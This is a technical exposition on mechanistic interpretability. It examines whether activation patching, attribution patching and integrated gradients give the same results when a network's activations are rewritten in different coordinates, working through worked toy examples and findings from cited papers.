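# Reparameterization invariance of gradient-based approximations to activation patching

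## Activation patching, its gradient estimates and changes of coordinates

Activation patching is an experiment that tests which internal parts of a neural network a given behaviour depends on. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. A researcher saves an internal value from a run on one input, substitutes it for the corresponding value in a run on a second input, and measures how the output changes. Each part of the network requires a separate run, which becomes slow in large models, so researchers often estimate the results from derivatives instead.

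A network's internal values, or activations, are lists of numbers, and the same activation can be written in different units, along rotated axes or on a logarithmic scale. If the rest of the computation is adjusted to match, the network's outputs don't change. A quantity computed from the activation is invariant under reparameterization if it doesn't change either. Some commonly used estimates lack this property, so the choice of coordinates can affect how important a part of the network appears to be.

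### One patch on one pair of prompts

A standard test case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which worked out how GPT-2 small picks the right name to end a sentence about two people. In *Attribution Patching*, Neel Nanda explains patching with a sentence of this kind: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". Nanda calls this the clean prompt, and its right continuation is "Mary". The corrupted prompt differs only in that Mary gives the bag, so the right continuation is "John".

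Comparing runs requires a single number computed from the output, called the metric M. Here M is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score a model assigns to a candidate next word before converting the scores into probabilities.

The researcher also chooses a site, the place in the network whose activation will be replaced. GPT-2 is a transformer, a network built from layers of attention heads and neurons. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, while neurons process each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a vector at each position (768 numbers in GPT-2 small) that passes from layer to layer. A site can be as small as one neuron at one position, which is a single number, or as large as a whole residual-stream vector.

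The experiment then goes as follows. Run the clean prompt and save the activation at the site. Run the corrupted prompt, overwrite the activation at the same site with the saved one, and let everything downstream recompute. Write a for the activation that was there before and a' for its replacement, and regard M as a function of the activation at this one site, with the rest of the corrupted run held fixed. The exact effect of the patch is

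M(a') − M(a).

The vector δ = a' − a is the patch difference. When Nanda patched the residual stream at each layer and position in turn, patching the early layers had a large effect only at the word that differs between the prompts. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last word of the sentence, as the information about who is giving the bag moved there.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list other names for the procedure, including causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation. They also warn that copying activations from the clean run to the corrupted run is a different experiment from copying them the other way. Suppose an output requires both components A and B. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run does not recover the output, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in the clean run destroys the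 output. In the notation above, reversing the direction exchanges a and a' and also changes the rest of the run, so M is a different function.

### The cost, and attribution patching

Activation patching requires one forward pass (a run of the network from input to output) for each site, and the whole series has to be repeated for each further pair of prompts. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron sites in Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Patching every site would therefore take 2.7 billion forward passes for that one prompt, which is impractical for a model of this size.

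Nanda's way around this relies on the gradient. The gradient of M at a, written ∇M(a), is the list of rates at which M changes when one coordinate of the activation moves slightly and the others stay put. A backward pass, the same procedure that supplies derivatives during training, yields this list for every site in the network at once. Attribution patching multiplies each rate by the distance that its coordinate has to travel and adds up the products:

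∇M(a) · δ = Σᵢ ∂M/∂aᵢ(a) · δᵢ.

This is the first-order Taylor estimate of M(a') − M(a), which would equal the effect if M were linear in the activation. Nanda developed it in a project at Anthropic and published it in 2023, though some later papers give the year as 2022. Kramár and colleagues also credit the expansion to earlier work by Figurnov and colleagues (2016) and Molchanov and colleagues (2017).

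For one pair of prompts, attribution patching takes two forward passes, which give a and a' at every site, and one backward pass. Nanda compares its speed with that of activation patching on GPT-2 XL, which is larger than GPT-2 small and has 48 layers and, by his formula, 1,200 attention heads. Activation patching takes 120,000 forward passes to patch each head at each position of a 100-token prompt. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, counting a backward pass as two forward passes, so it is about 30,000 times faster. Nanda concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, since a sensible researcher would patch coarse sites first and split up only the important ones.

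The gradient estimate applies the slope at a to the whole change from a to a', so it can be wrong when the slope varies in between. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, a function that rises with slope 1 until the variable reaches 1 and is flat from there on. If M is this function, patching a single neuron from 0 to 2 has a true effect of 1, but the slope at 0 is 1 and the patch difference is 2, so the estimate is 2. Patching from 2 to 0 has a true effect of −1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the estimate is 0.

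*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) expresses the error through the Hessian of M, the matrix H of second derivatives. Its entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which M's slope along coordinate i changes as coordinate j changes. The leading term of the error is ½ δᵀHδ, half the sum of all products Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ, with H evaluated at a. Attribution patching is therefore accurate if M's slopes change little between a and a'. Nanda found it decent for the outputs of single heads but bad for whole residual-stream vectors. The errors can be large enough that *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses some of the available compute for exact patches to correct the remaining estimates.

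### Integrated gradients at one site

A natural repair is to look at more than one slope. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients to divide a network's prediction among its input features, such as the pixels of an image, and Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use it as an estimate of patching effects. For a patch at one site, coordinate i receives the share

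IGᵢ = δᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂aᵢ(a + tδ) dt.

As t runs from 0 to 1, the point a + tδ moves along the straight line from a to a'. The integral is the average slope of M in coordinate i along that line, so the formula is attribution patching with the average slope in place of the slope at a. In the example with the flat stretch, the slope is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives 1, the true effect.

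Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the shares of all coordinates always add up to M(a') − M(a), a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because integrating the rate of change of M along the line gives the total change. In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a sum over finitely many points, which reintroduces a small error. Marks and colleagues use 10 points, while *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, gives 20 to 300 as typical for integrated gradients. The survey still ranks integrated gradients as the most widely used method of its family.

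Integrated gradients is an inefficient way to compute the total change M(a') − M(a) for a single site, because it needs a forward and a backward pass for every point on the line, whereas one forward pass gives the total exactly. Zhang and Wang estimate that running it head by head with 10 points takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more. The method is more practical when many sites share the passes. Marks and colleagues note that sites can share passes if they do not feed into one another, so the extra compute grows with the number of points and the depth of the computation. Integrated gradients is also useful when a researcher wants to know how the total divides among the coordinates of a site.

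A site with two coordinates shows how a total differs from its shares. Let M(a₁, a₂) = a₁a₂, and let the patch change the activation from (1, 1) to (3, 2), so δ = (2, 1).

| | a₁ | a₂ | both coordinates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact patching (each column a separate experiment) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients along the line from (1, 1) to (3, 2) | 3 | 2 | 5 |

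Patching a₁ alone raises M from 1 to 3, patching a₂ alone raises it to 2, and patching both raises it to 6. The joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 2 because the coordinates multiply each other. Attribution patching is exact when each coordinate is its own site, but when the site is the pair, it omits this interaction, which is the Hessian term ½ δᵀHδ. Integrated gradients includes the interaction and gives half of it to each coordinate, so it attributes 3 to a₁ and 2 to a₂, although patching them separately raises M by only 2 and 1.

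### Writing the same activation in other coordinates

A coordinate change, or reparameterization, is an invertible map φ that rewrites the activation as b = φ(a). For the network to compute the same outputs as before, whatever comes after the site has to start by undoing φ. As a function of the new coordinates the metric becomes

M̃(b) = M(φ⁻¹(b)),

or M composed with the inverse of φ. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, set up the same construction for the weights of a network, and the calculus carries over to activations without alteration. They distinguish it from a symmetry, which moves from one setting of the weights to another while the function stays the same. A coordinate change leaves the network in the state it was in and relabels that state, and the price is a second function, M̃ beside M.

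Converting gradients between the old and new coordinates requires the Jacobian of φ, the matrix of rates ∂bᵢ/∂aⱼ at which each new coordinate changes with each old one. Both φ and its inverse must therefore be differentiable.

We can also describe the two-coordinate site by its sum and difference, b₁ = a₁ + a₂ and b₂ = a₁ − a₂. The metric M = a₁a₂ then becomes M̃ = (b₁² − b₂²)/4. The activation (1, 1) becomes (2, 0), and its replacement (3, 2) becomes (5, 1). The metric still equals 1 and 6 at these points, but the gradient at the starting point changes from (1, 1) to (1, 0), and the patch difference changes from (2, 1) to (3, 1). Since both factors in the attribution patching formula have changed, we need to check whether their product has changed too.

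Researchers face such choices in ordinary work. Nanda computes an attribution for each coordinate in the standard basis, the axes in which the software happens to store the vector, and says that the approach is also meaningful in other bases. A researcher can also read a neuron's value before or after its activation function, the nonlinear function it applies to its input. If that function is invertible, the two readings are coordinates for the same site, and the relation between them is nonlinear.

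Whether a coordinate change matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. Often this is the total effect of patching a site, a single number for the whole vector. With exact patching, a coordinate change doesn't alter that number as long as the patch replaces the whole vector and the replacement is converted to the new coordinates along with everything else. If the patch overwrites only some coordinates, the effect can change, because the new coordinates may mix the overwritten ones with those left alone. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) makes this limit precise for representations divided into blocks.

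A single coordinate's share can be compared before and after the change only if the coordinate still exists afterwards. It does when φ rescales each coordinate separately. In the example, however, the sum b₁ has no counterpart among a₁ and a₂, so its share has no earlier value to compare with.

In practice, attribution patching is mostly used to rank sites. Kramár and colleagues sort all sites by the size of the estimate and run exact patches from the top of the list down. Overestimating a site wastes one forward pass. If an estimate is far too small, the researcher may stop before reaching that site, so a coordinate change that shrinks the estimate at one site and leaves the others unchanged can hide an important component.

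The exact effect of replacing a whole site and the total of integrated gradients are the same in every coordinate system. Attribution patching is guaranteed to give the same number only under affine changes of coordinates, which consist of an invertible matrix and a constant shift. The shares that integrated gradients assigns to single coordinates can change if the new coordinates turn the straight line between the two activations into a curve, even if each coordinate is transformed separately.

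## Which coordinate changes leave exact patching unchanged

Exact patching of a whole site gives the same number in every coordinate system. If φ rewrites the activation as b = φ(a), the metric becomes M̃(b) = M(φ⁻¹(b)), the patch replaces φ(a) with φ(a'), and the effect is

M̃(φ(a')) − M̃(φ(a)) = M(φ⁻¹(φ(a'))) − M(φ⁻¹(φ(a))) = M(a') − M(a).

The proof requires only that φ be invertible. φ can be nonlinear and doesn't have to be differentiable, since the exact effect contains no gradient. For instance, patching a neuron before an invertible activation function has the same effect as patching it afterwards.

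*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version, in which the coordinate change covers all the variables of a network at once. It treats the network as a causal model, a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. A bijective translation rewrites the variables with an invertible map τ and replaces the old rules F with τ ∘ F ∘ τ⁻¹, which converts back to the old variables, applies the old rules, and converts forward again. Fixing a variable in the new model then has the same consequences as a matching operation on the old model.

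Patching one variable in the new coordinates can correspond to changing several variables in the old ones. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, x₁ and x₂. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees and stores the result in y₁ and y₂, so each of these is a mixture of both inputs. Undoing the rotation makes y₁ equal to x₁ and y₂ equal to x₂. Overwriting the new y₁ then changes only the stored copy of x₁, but in the old coordinates the same operation changes both y₁ and y₂.

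### Patching part of a site

Patching part of a site holds the rest fixed, and the choice of coordinates determines what the rest is. Consider again M = a₁a₂ and the earlier patch from (1, 1) to (3, 2). Overwriting only a₁ raises M from 1 to 3, an effect of 2. If we instead describe the site by a₁ and the sum s = a₁ + a₂, then M = a₁(s − a₁) and the patch goes from (1, 2) to (3, 5). Overwriting a₁ with 3 while s stays at 2 makes a₂ equal −1, so M falls to −3, an effect of −4. The two effects have opposite signs even though a₁ changes from 1 to 3 in both cases. Replacing both coordinates has an effect of 5 in either description.

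Researchers often patch a direction instead of a single coordinate. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, write the result of patching along a unit vector v as

a + (v · a' − v · a) v.

This moves the activation along v until its projection onto v matches that of a', and leaves the components at right angles to v unchanged. Rotations preserve right angles, but unequal rescalings do not. With M = a₁a₂ and v along the diagonal (1, 1), the patch moves the activation from (1, 1) to (2.5, 2.5), an effect of 5.25. If we measure a₂ in units half as large, so that b₂ = 2a₂, the diagonal becomes the direction (1, 2), and the same formula moves the activation to (2.2, 2.2) in the old units, an effect of 3.84. Both patches move along the same line, but the formula makes a₁ + a₂ match its replacement value in the old units and a₁ + 4a₂ in the new ones.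 To reproduce the original patch in the new units, a researcher has to convert both the direction of movement and the quantity to be matched.

A direction patch can have an effect where the whole-site patch has none. Let M = a₂, and let the patch difference be (2, 0), so the two runs differ only in a₁, which does not affect M. Replacing the whole activation, or either coordinate alone, leaves M unchanged. Patching along the diagonal moves the activation by (1, 1) and raises M by 1. Makelov and colleagues call the a₁ direction causally disconnected and the a₂ direction dormant, because a₂ could affect the output but hardly varies between ordinary runs.

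Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in GPT-2 small, on sentences about two people like the one with John and Mary. They used an optimisation procedure called distributed alignment search to look for a direction that carries the order of the two names. Patching along the direction they found among the neurons of layer 8 reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, whereas replacing the activations of all those neurons increased it by 8%. After they removed the component of the direction that the next weight matrix maps to zero, the reduction was only 13.5%. The effect of patching the whole site is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the coordinates, but it isn't decisive, since two real effects inside a site can cancel.

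Partial patches can also create activations that the network never produces by itself, and whether they do depends on the coordinates. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, consider natural activations that fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of one activation with the second coordinate of another can give a point outside the disc, at distance r√2 from the centre. They prove that, with enough patches, the same happens for most shapes other than a box aligned with the axes. But in polar coordinates around its centre, the disc is such a box, because the radius runs from 0 to r and the angle can take any value. Combining the radius of one activation with the angle of another therefore never leaves the disc.

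### Sites as blocks

Even when a researcher patches a whole site, such as one attention head, the other heads in the same layer keep their values from the current run, so the measured effect depends on them. Vaidvanathan and Arbour (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, separate out this dependence as an interaction term. In the GPT-2 circuit that picks the right name, they found that patching missed or exaggerated the importance of some components because that importance depended on the state of others. A coordinate change that mixes two heads would change what is held fixed during patching, just as replacing a₂ by a sum did within a site.

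Zaghw and colleagues determine exactly how much mixing of coordinates is harmless. They divide the coordinates into blocks and study when a simpler, human-readable model of the computation remains valid after a coordinate change. The simpler model is a constructive abstraction if it computes each of its concepts from a separate block, and if fixing a whole block to some value has the same consequences as fixing its concept to the corresponding value. For the name task, one block might hold which name occurs twice and another might hold where it occurs.

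By their theorem, an invertible map T of the coordinates preserves every constructive abstraction built on the given blocks if and only if T is a block-diagonal change followed by a compatible permutation. The block-diagonal change rewrites each block separately, possibly nonlinearly. The permutation then reorders the coordinates. It is compatible if it only exchanges coordinates that have the same set of possible values. The researcher has to track where each block has gone.

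These changes are safe because, if a map D rewrites a block on its own, overwriting the block with a' becomes overwriting it with D(a'), and the other blocks don't change. For the converse, Zaghw and colleagues use the abstraction that treats each complete block as one concept. If this abstraction is still constructive after the change, each old block must be a function of a single new block. The function must be one-to-one, since otherwise two new states would correspond to the same old state. T therefore converts each block separately, apart from the reordering.

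They illustrate what goes wrong outside this class with two binary variables, each its own block. The new coordinates are y₁ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and y₂ = x₂, where ⊕ is exclusive or (XOR), which equals 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise. The intervention sets x₁ to 0. Applying it in the new coordinates means converting back to x, setting x₁ to 0 and converting forward:

| (y₁, y₂) before | (x₁, x₂) | after setting x₁ to 0 | (y₁, y₂) after |
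| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

In every row, y₁ ends up equal to y₂. Setting x₁ to a fixed value now means copying y₂ into y₁, so the value written to y₁ depends on the current state. The concepts also no longer have separate blocks, because recovering x₁ requires both y₁ and y₂, and recovering x₂ also requires y₂. Setting x₁ is therefore no longer a patch on one coordinate, although the new model still predicts the right outcomes because the translation is bijective.

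A map outside the class must break at least one abstraction, but it may preserve the one a researcher cares about. For example, four binary variables could form two blocks, (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄), with the concepts x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₃ ⊕ x₄. Replacing x₁ with x₁ ⊕ x₃ and x₂ with x₂ ⊕ x₃ mixes the blocks but leaves both concepts unchanged, because the two copies of x₃ cancel in the first concept and the second depends only on x₃ and x₄.

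If each neuron is its own site, the theorem allows only componentwise changes and reordering. These preserve the exact effect of patching any set of neurons, and so any average of such effects, including Shapley values. If a site is a whole residual-stream vector, any invertible change within that vector preserves the exact effect of patching it. The theorem applies only to deterministic models, exact abstractions, and interventions that fix complete blocks.

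### Replacement values computed in coordinates

The invariance proof assumes that the replacement a' becomes φ(a') in the new coordinates. Resampling meets this assumption automatically, because a' comes from another run, and recording that run in the new coordinates gives φ(a'). Other experiments calculate the replacement from the coordinates, and the calculation may give different activations in different coordinate systems.

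Mean ablation, for example, removes the information at a site by overwriting its activation with an average over many runs. Suppose a neuron's activation a is 0 in one run and 2 in another, so its mean is 1. In the coordinate b = exp(a), the values are 1 and 7.39, and their mean is 4.19, whereas converting the old mean gives e, about 2.72. Overwriting b with 4.19 is the same as setting a to 1.43. If M = a and the current value of a is 0, the exact effect of mean ablation is 1 in the old coordinate and 1.43 in the new one, because the two ablations are different patches.

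An affine change φ(a) = Wa + c avoids the discrepancy, because the average of Wa + c is W times the average of a, plus c. Among continuous changes, only affine ones avoid it for every pair of activations, because φ must send the midpoint of any two activations to the midpoint of their images. This condition is Jensen's functional equation, and its continuous solutions are the affine maps.

Zero ablation replaces the activation with zero, so its effect is unchanged under exactly those coordinate changes that map 0 to 0. These include multiplying by an invertible matrix and cubing a coordinate, although cubing changes the effect of mean ablation. Adding a constant leaves mean ablation unchanged but alters zero ablation. If b = a + 3, for example, setting b to 0 sets a to −3. If b = exp(a), no value of a corresponds to b = 0, so zero ablation in the new coordinate produces a value that the network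 can't convert back to a.

Additive steering pushes a model toward some behaviour by adding a fixed vector to the activation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write it as h := h + αv, where h is the activation, v the steering vector and α its strength. Under b = Wa + c, adding αWv to b has the same effect as adding αv to a. Under a nonlinear change, generally no fixed vector gives the same result. For example, if b = exp(a), adding 1 to a multiplies b by e, so the amount to add to b depends on its starting value.

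| Experiment | New activation | Changes that always preserve it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resampling | recorded in another run | all invertible changes |
| Mean ablation | average over many runs | affine changes |
| Zero ablation | zero | changes that send 0 to 0 |
| Additive steering | current activation plus a fixed vector | affine changes, if the matrix also acts on the vector |

A researcher who patches in a particular activation, such as a = 1, can always convert it to the new coordinates and repeat the same experiment. The result can depend on the coordinates when the researcher instead reapplies a rule such as "take the mean" or "set to zero" in each coordinate system. To get a typical effect that doesn't depend on coordinates, one can patch in activations sampled from many runs and average the effects instead of the activations, since each effect is invariant.

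Even resampling can depend on the choice of coordinates if the replacement is chosen by distance. In an experiment with small synthetic autoencoders, networks trained to compress and reconstruct data, Zaghw and colleagues needed to set a concept that many block values could represent. They chose the value closest to the current one in straight-line distance, which they note is a convenient choice but not the only one. In rescaled coordinates, a different value could be closest. They then converted the chosen value for four separately trained autoencoders, using fitted maps between matching blocks. In all four, the edited outputs were close to the intended ones, with squared errors of about 1% of the variance in the data.

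### Changes that a transformer's weights can absorb

So far, the rewritten network has undone φ in an extra step before continuing. Sometimes φ and its inverse can instead be absorbed into the weights, so that a network with the same architecture produces the new coordinates and reads them directly. The coordinate change then gives a symmetry in Kristiadi and colleagues' sense, because two different sets of weights produce the same outputs. There is no behavioural reason to prefer either set, so it is troubling if a measure of importance differs between them.

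Attention heads leave the most freedom. A head computes a query vector q at the position that receives information and a key vector k at each position it can read from, and the dot product q · k determines how much it reads from there. For any invertible matrix A,

(Aq) · ((A⁻¹)ᵀk) = qᵀAᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀk = q · k.

Multiplying the query weights by A and the key weights by (A⁻¹)ᵀ therefore leaves the head's behaviour unchanged. Many newer models rotate queries and keys by a position-dependent angle before taking the dot product, so in those models A must also commute with the rotations. GPT-2 doesn't use these rotations, so any invertible A works.

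The residual stream allows fewer coordinate changes. Every component reads it through a weight matrix and adds its output through another, so without normalisation these matrices could absorb any invertible matrix. But transformers normalise the vector before each component reads it. The simplest version divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation preserves. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, and we can move these factors into the next weight matrix before rotating. Multiplying the whole stream by one positive number also makes almost no difference, because the division cancels it except for the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. GPT-2 also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so a rotation of its stream must keep the direction (1, 1, …, 1) in place unless we first move the subtraction into the weights.

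The weights can compensate for any reordering of the neurons. If the activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, they can also compensate for rescaling each neuron by its own positive factor, with the neuron's incoming weights and bias multiplied by that factor and its outgoing weights divided by it. This rescaling doesn't work for GELU, the smooth function similar to ReLU that GPT-2 uses, because doubling GELU's input doesn't exactly double its output.

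Most nonlinear coordinate changes can't be absorbed into a network's weights without changing its architecture. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation a by a matrix W that maps different activations to different results. For the layer to compute the same result from b = φ(a), some matrix W' and constant c' must satisfy W'b + c' = Wφ⁻¹(b) for every b. Because W loses no information, we can solve this for φ⁻¹(b). The solution is affine in b, so φ must be affine too. The residual stream is another obstacle because components add their outputs to it, and a nonlinear change turns addition into a different operation. Extra layers could perform that operation, but they would change the architecture. A nonlinear change may still be possible where W ignores some directions. Grant and colleagues point out that a change δ with Wδ = 0 has no effect on what W computes, so a nonlinear change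 confined to such directions wouldn't affect the next layer's output, though earlier layers would still have to produce it.

Weights can absorb some shifts, and these shifts change the effect of zero ablation. An attention head takes a weighted average of value vectors from different positions, and an output matrix W_O writes the result to the residual stream. The attention weights sum to 1, so adding a constant c to every value vector adds c to the average. GPT-2 has a bias after W_O, and subtracting W_O c from it restores the original outputs. Zero-ablating the head at this average removes the added c, but the altered bias still subtracts W_O c. Zero ablation therefore has different effects in two networks that compute the same function. Resampling and mean ablation have the same effects in both, which is a reason to prefer them even for a researcher who doesn't care about nonlinear coordinates.

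### How much invariance to demand

Researchers disagree about which transformations an explanation of a network ought to survive. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, want to define interpretability itself by symmetries, in their sense of transformations that preserve structure. They propose four:

- Inference equivariance: translating an input into the user's terms and predicting from there gives the same answer as running the model and translating its output.
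- Information invariance: the model keeps the input information that its task requires and discards the rest.
- Concept-closure invariance: the model's concepts have the same meaning as the user's.
- Structural invariance: the model belongs to a class that the user can reason about, such as linear models.

They argue that an explicit list makes interpretability testable, and they use it to reject methods such as attribution to input features, including integrated gradients. In their view, these methods fail information invariance because they work in the original input space and don't guarantee a smaller representation that holds only what matters. But these conditions concern the relation between a model and its user, so they don't determine which hidden coordinates are equivalent. The exact effect of replacing a residual-stream vector is invariant under every coordinate change, but a user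 may learn very little from it about what the vector represents.

Joshi and colleagues reply that the proposal doesn't explain how a violated symmetry causes existing methods to fail in practice. They also warn of a streetlight effect, in which researchers who privilege symmetries that humans find natural may overlook important structure in the model that lacks those symmetries. The first objection is fair for the general proposal, but the link to practical failures is easy to show for coordinate changes. Zero-ablating a GPT-2 head can give different results for two parameterizations of the same function, so a researcher who ranks heads by zero ablation may rank them differently depending on the parameterization.

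They suggest that the task should determine how precisely a network's internal variables must be recovered. A researcher can often recover these variables only up to some class of transformations, and the conclusion should hold throughout that class. For binary classification, they suggest that recovery up to an affine change is enough, because such a change preserves whether a flat boundary can separate two groups. Steering would need recovery up to changes within blocks, and editing a single piece of knowledge would need recovery of individual elements. The requirement for steering is too weak if changes within a block may be nonlinear, as they may in Zaghw and colleagues' theorem. Such a change preserves the effect of overwriting a complete block, but not the effect of adding a fixed vector to it.

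Allowing every invertible change creates a more serious problem when researchers search for the coordinates that fit their hypothesis. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study this search. A researcher proposes an algorithm, looks for an invertible alignment map φ, and patches some coordinates of φ(a) to see whether the network responds as the algorithm predicts. They prove that if φ can be any invertible map, a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network under five assumptions:

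- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room to place the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the freedom comes from patching only part of φ(a). A partial patch combines coordinates from two runs, and many of these combinations never occur in an ordinary run. An unrestricted φ can match each new combination with an activation that produces the desired output. Whole-site patching gives no such freedom, because φ cancels out of the result.

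Experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this. They tested an algorithm for the name task on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, measuring how often the patched network gave the answer that the algorithm predicted. With nonlinear maps, the match was perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map achieved a nearly perfect match throughout training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model.

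The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. The experiments used held-out test examples, however, so the practical results can't be dismissed as memorised training cases. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction means little without an assumption about how networks encode information. Restricting φ to linear maps is one such assumption, and it has some support because transformer components read the residual stream through matrices.

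The restriction isn't sufficient, though. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to an English language model that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections. A direction halfway between this neuron and the one that controls singular and plural verbs would make gender appear to determine whether the next verb is "is" or "are". This resembles the dormant pathway of Makelov and colleagues, but it links two unrelated concepts, and the model uses the verb neuron in ordinary runs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then searched trained models with linear maps and found features of this kind in both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

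## Attribution patching under linear and nonlinear coordinate changes

Attribution patching can give different estimates in different coordinate systems, whereas exact patching of a whole site gives the same result in all of them. A coordinate change alters both the gradient and the patch difference, and the estimate stays the same only if the two effects cancel.

### How the gradient and the patch difference change

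Let J be the Jacobian of φ at the starting activation a. By the chain rule, the gradient of the rewritten metric M̃ at φ(a) is

∇M̃ = (J⁻¹)ᵀ ∇M.

The inverse appears because a gradient measures change per unit. If we measure a coordinate in units half as large, its values double and M changes half as much per unit. *Concept Gradient* (2022) uses the same rule to estimate how strongly a prediction depends on human concepts that a nonlinear function g computes from the input. Unlike a coordinate change with a differentiable inverse, g often has a Jacobian with no inverse. Infinitely many matrices could then take the inverse's place, and the method uses the pseudoinverse.

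The patch difference in the new coordinates is φ(a') − φ(a). For an affine change φ(a) = Wa + c, the constant cancels, the difference is Wδ, and J is W everywhere. The new estimate is therefore

(W⁻¹)ᵀ∇M · Wδ = ∇Mᵀ W⁻¹ W δ = ∇M · δ.

This invariance holds for every metric, every patch and every invertible W. It extends to the affine changes that a transformer's weights can absorb, so attribution patching gives the same estimate at corresponding sites in two networks related by such a change.

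The gradient alone is not invariant to reparameterization. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) rescaled paired weight matrices in attention heads, for instance multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c. The model's outputs stay the same, but the gradient for the query weights is divided by c and the gradient for the key weights is multiplied by c. In 66 tests on classifiers of English text, the three heads with the largest gradients before rescaling and the three with the largest gradients after it had a median of one head in common. In the worst case, Kim removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads from a sentiment classifier, once using the ranking from before rescaling and once using the ranking from after. The two sets of removed heads differed in four heads, and the pruned models reached accuracies of 50.92% and 94.84%. Kim also proves that suitable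 factors can produce any ranking of heads whose gradients are nonzero. These gradients are with respect to weights, but the chain rule applies to activations in the same way, and Kim notes that multiplying an activation by its gradient cancels this kind of rescaling.

The gradient has to multiply a difference for the constant c to cancel as well. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate, which left the predictions and gradients unchanged. The gradient multiplied by the pixel value did change. Integrated gradients stayed the same when the baseline was a black image, because black moved from 0 to −1 along with the digits, but they changed when the baseline was an image of zeros.

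When the patched activation a' comes from another run, a constant shift moves a and a' together, so the estimate doesn't change, just as when measuring from the black image. For zero ablation, the estimate is −∇M · a. A constant shift changes both this estimate and the exact effect of zero ablation.

Changing the coordinates at one site also does not change the estimates at any other site. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that, by the chain rule, the gradient of the output with respect to the input does not depend on the intermediate quantities used to compute it. The same is true of the gradient with respect to an internal site.

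### One patch in four coordinate systems

Let M = xy, with x and y positive, and let the patch change the activation from (1, 1) to (2, 3). M rises from 1 to 6, so the exact effect is 5. The table gives the attribution patching estimate in four coordinate systems.

| Coordinates | M in these coordinates | Gradient at the start | Patch difference | Terms | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
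| x, y | xy | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| u = x + y, v = x − y | (u² − v²)/4 | (1, 0) | (3, −1) | 3 and 0 | 3 |
| p = ln x, q = ln y | exp(p + q) | (1, 1) | (0.69, 1.10) | 0.69 and 1.10 | 1.79 |
| r = x², s = y² | √(rs) | (½, ½) | (3, 8) | 1.5 and 4 | 5.5 |

Changing to the sum and difference is linear, so the estimate stays at 3. It is still off by 2, which shows that invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy. Using logarithms makes the estimate worse and using squares makes it better, although both only transform each coordinate separately.

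The linear change preserves the total of 3 but not the terms, which go from 1 and 2 to 3 and 0. If x and y were two neurons, a researcher would conclude from the first row that y matters twice as much as x. From the second row, only their sum would seem to matter. M also depends on v, but its slope in v is zero at the starting point, where x = y.

A linear change preserves the individual terms for every metric and patch only if it reorders the coordinates and multiplies each one by a nonzero number. The new term i contains the factor wᵢ · δ, where wᵢ is row i of W. If this term always equals the old term j, it must be zero whenever δⱼ = 0, so only the j-th entry of wᵢ can be nonzero.

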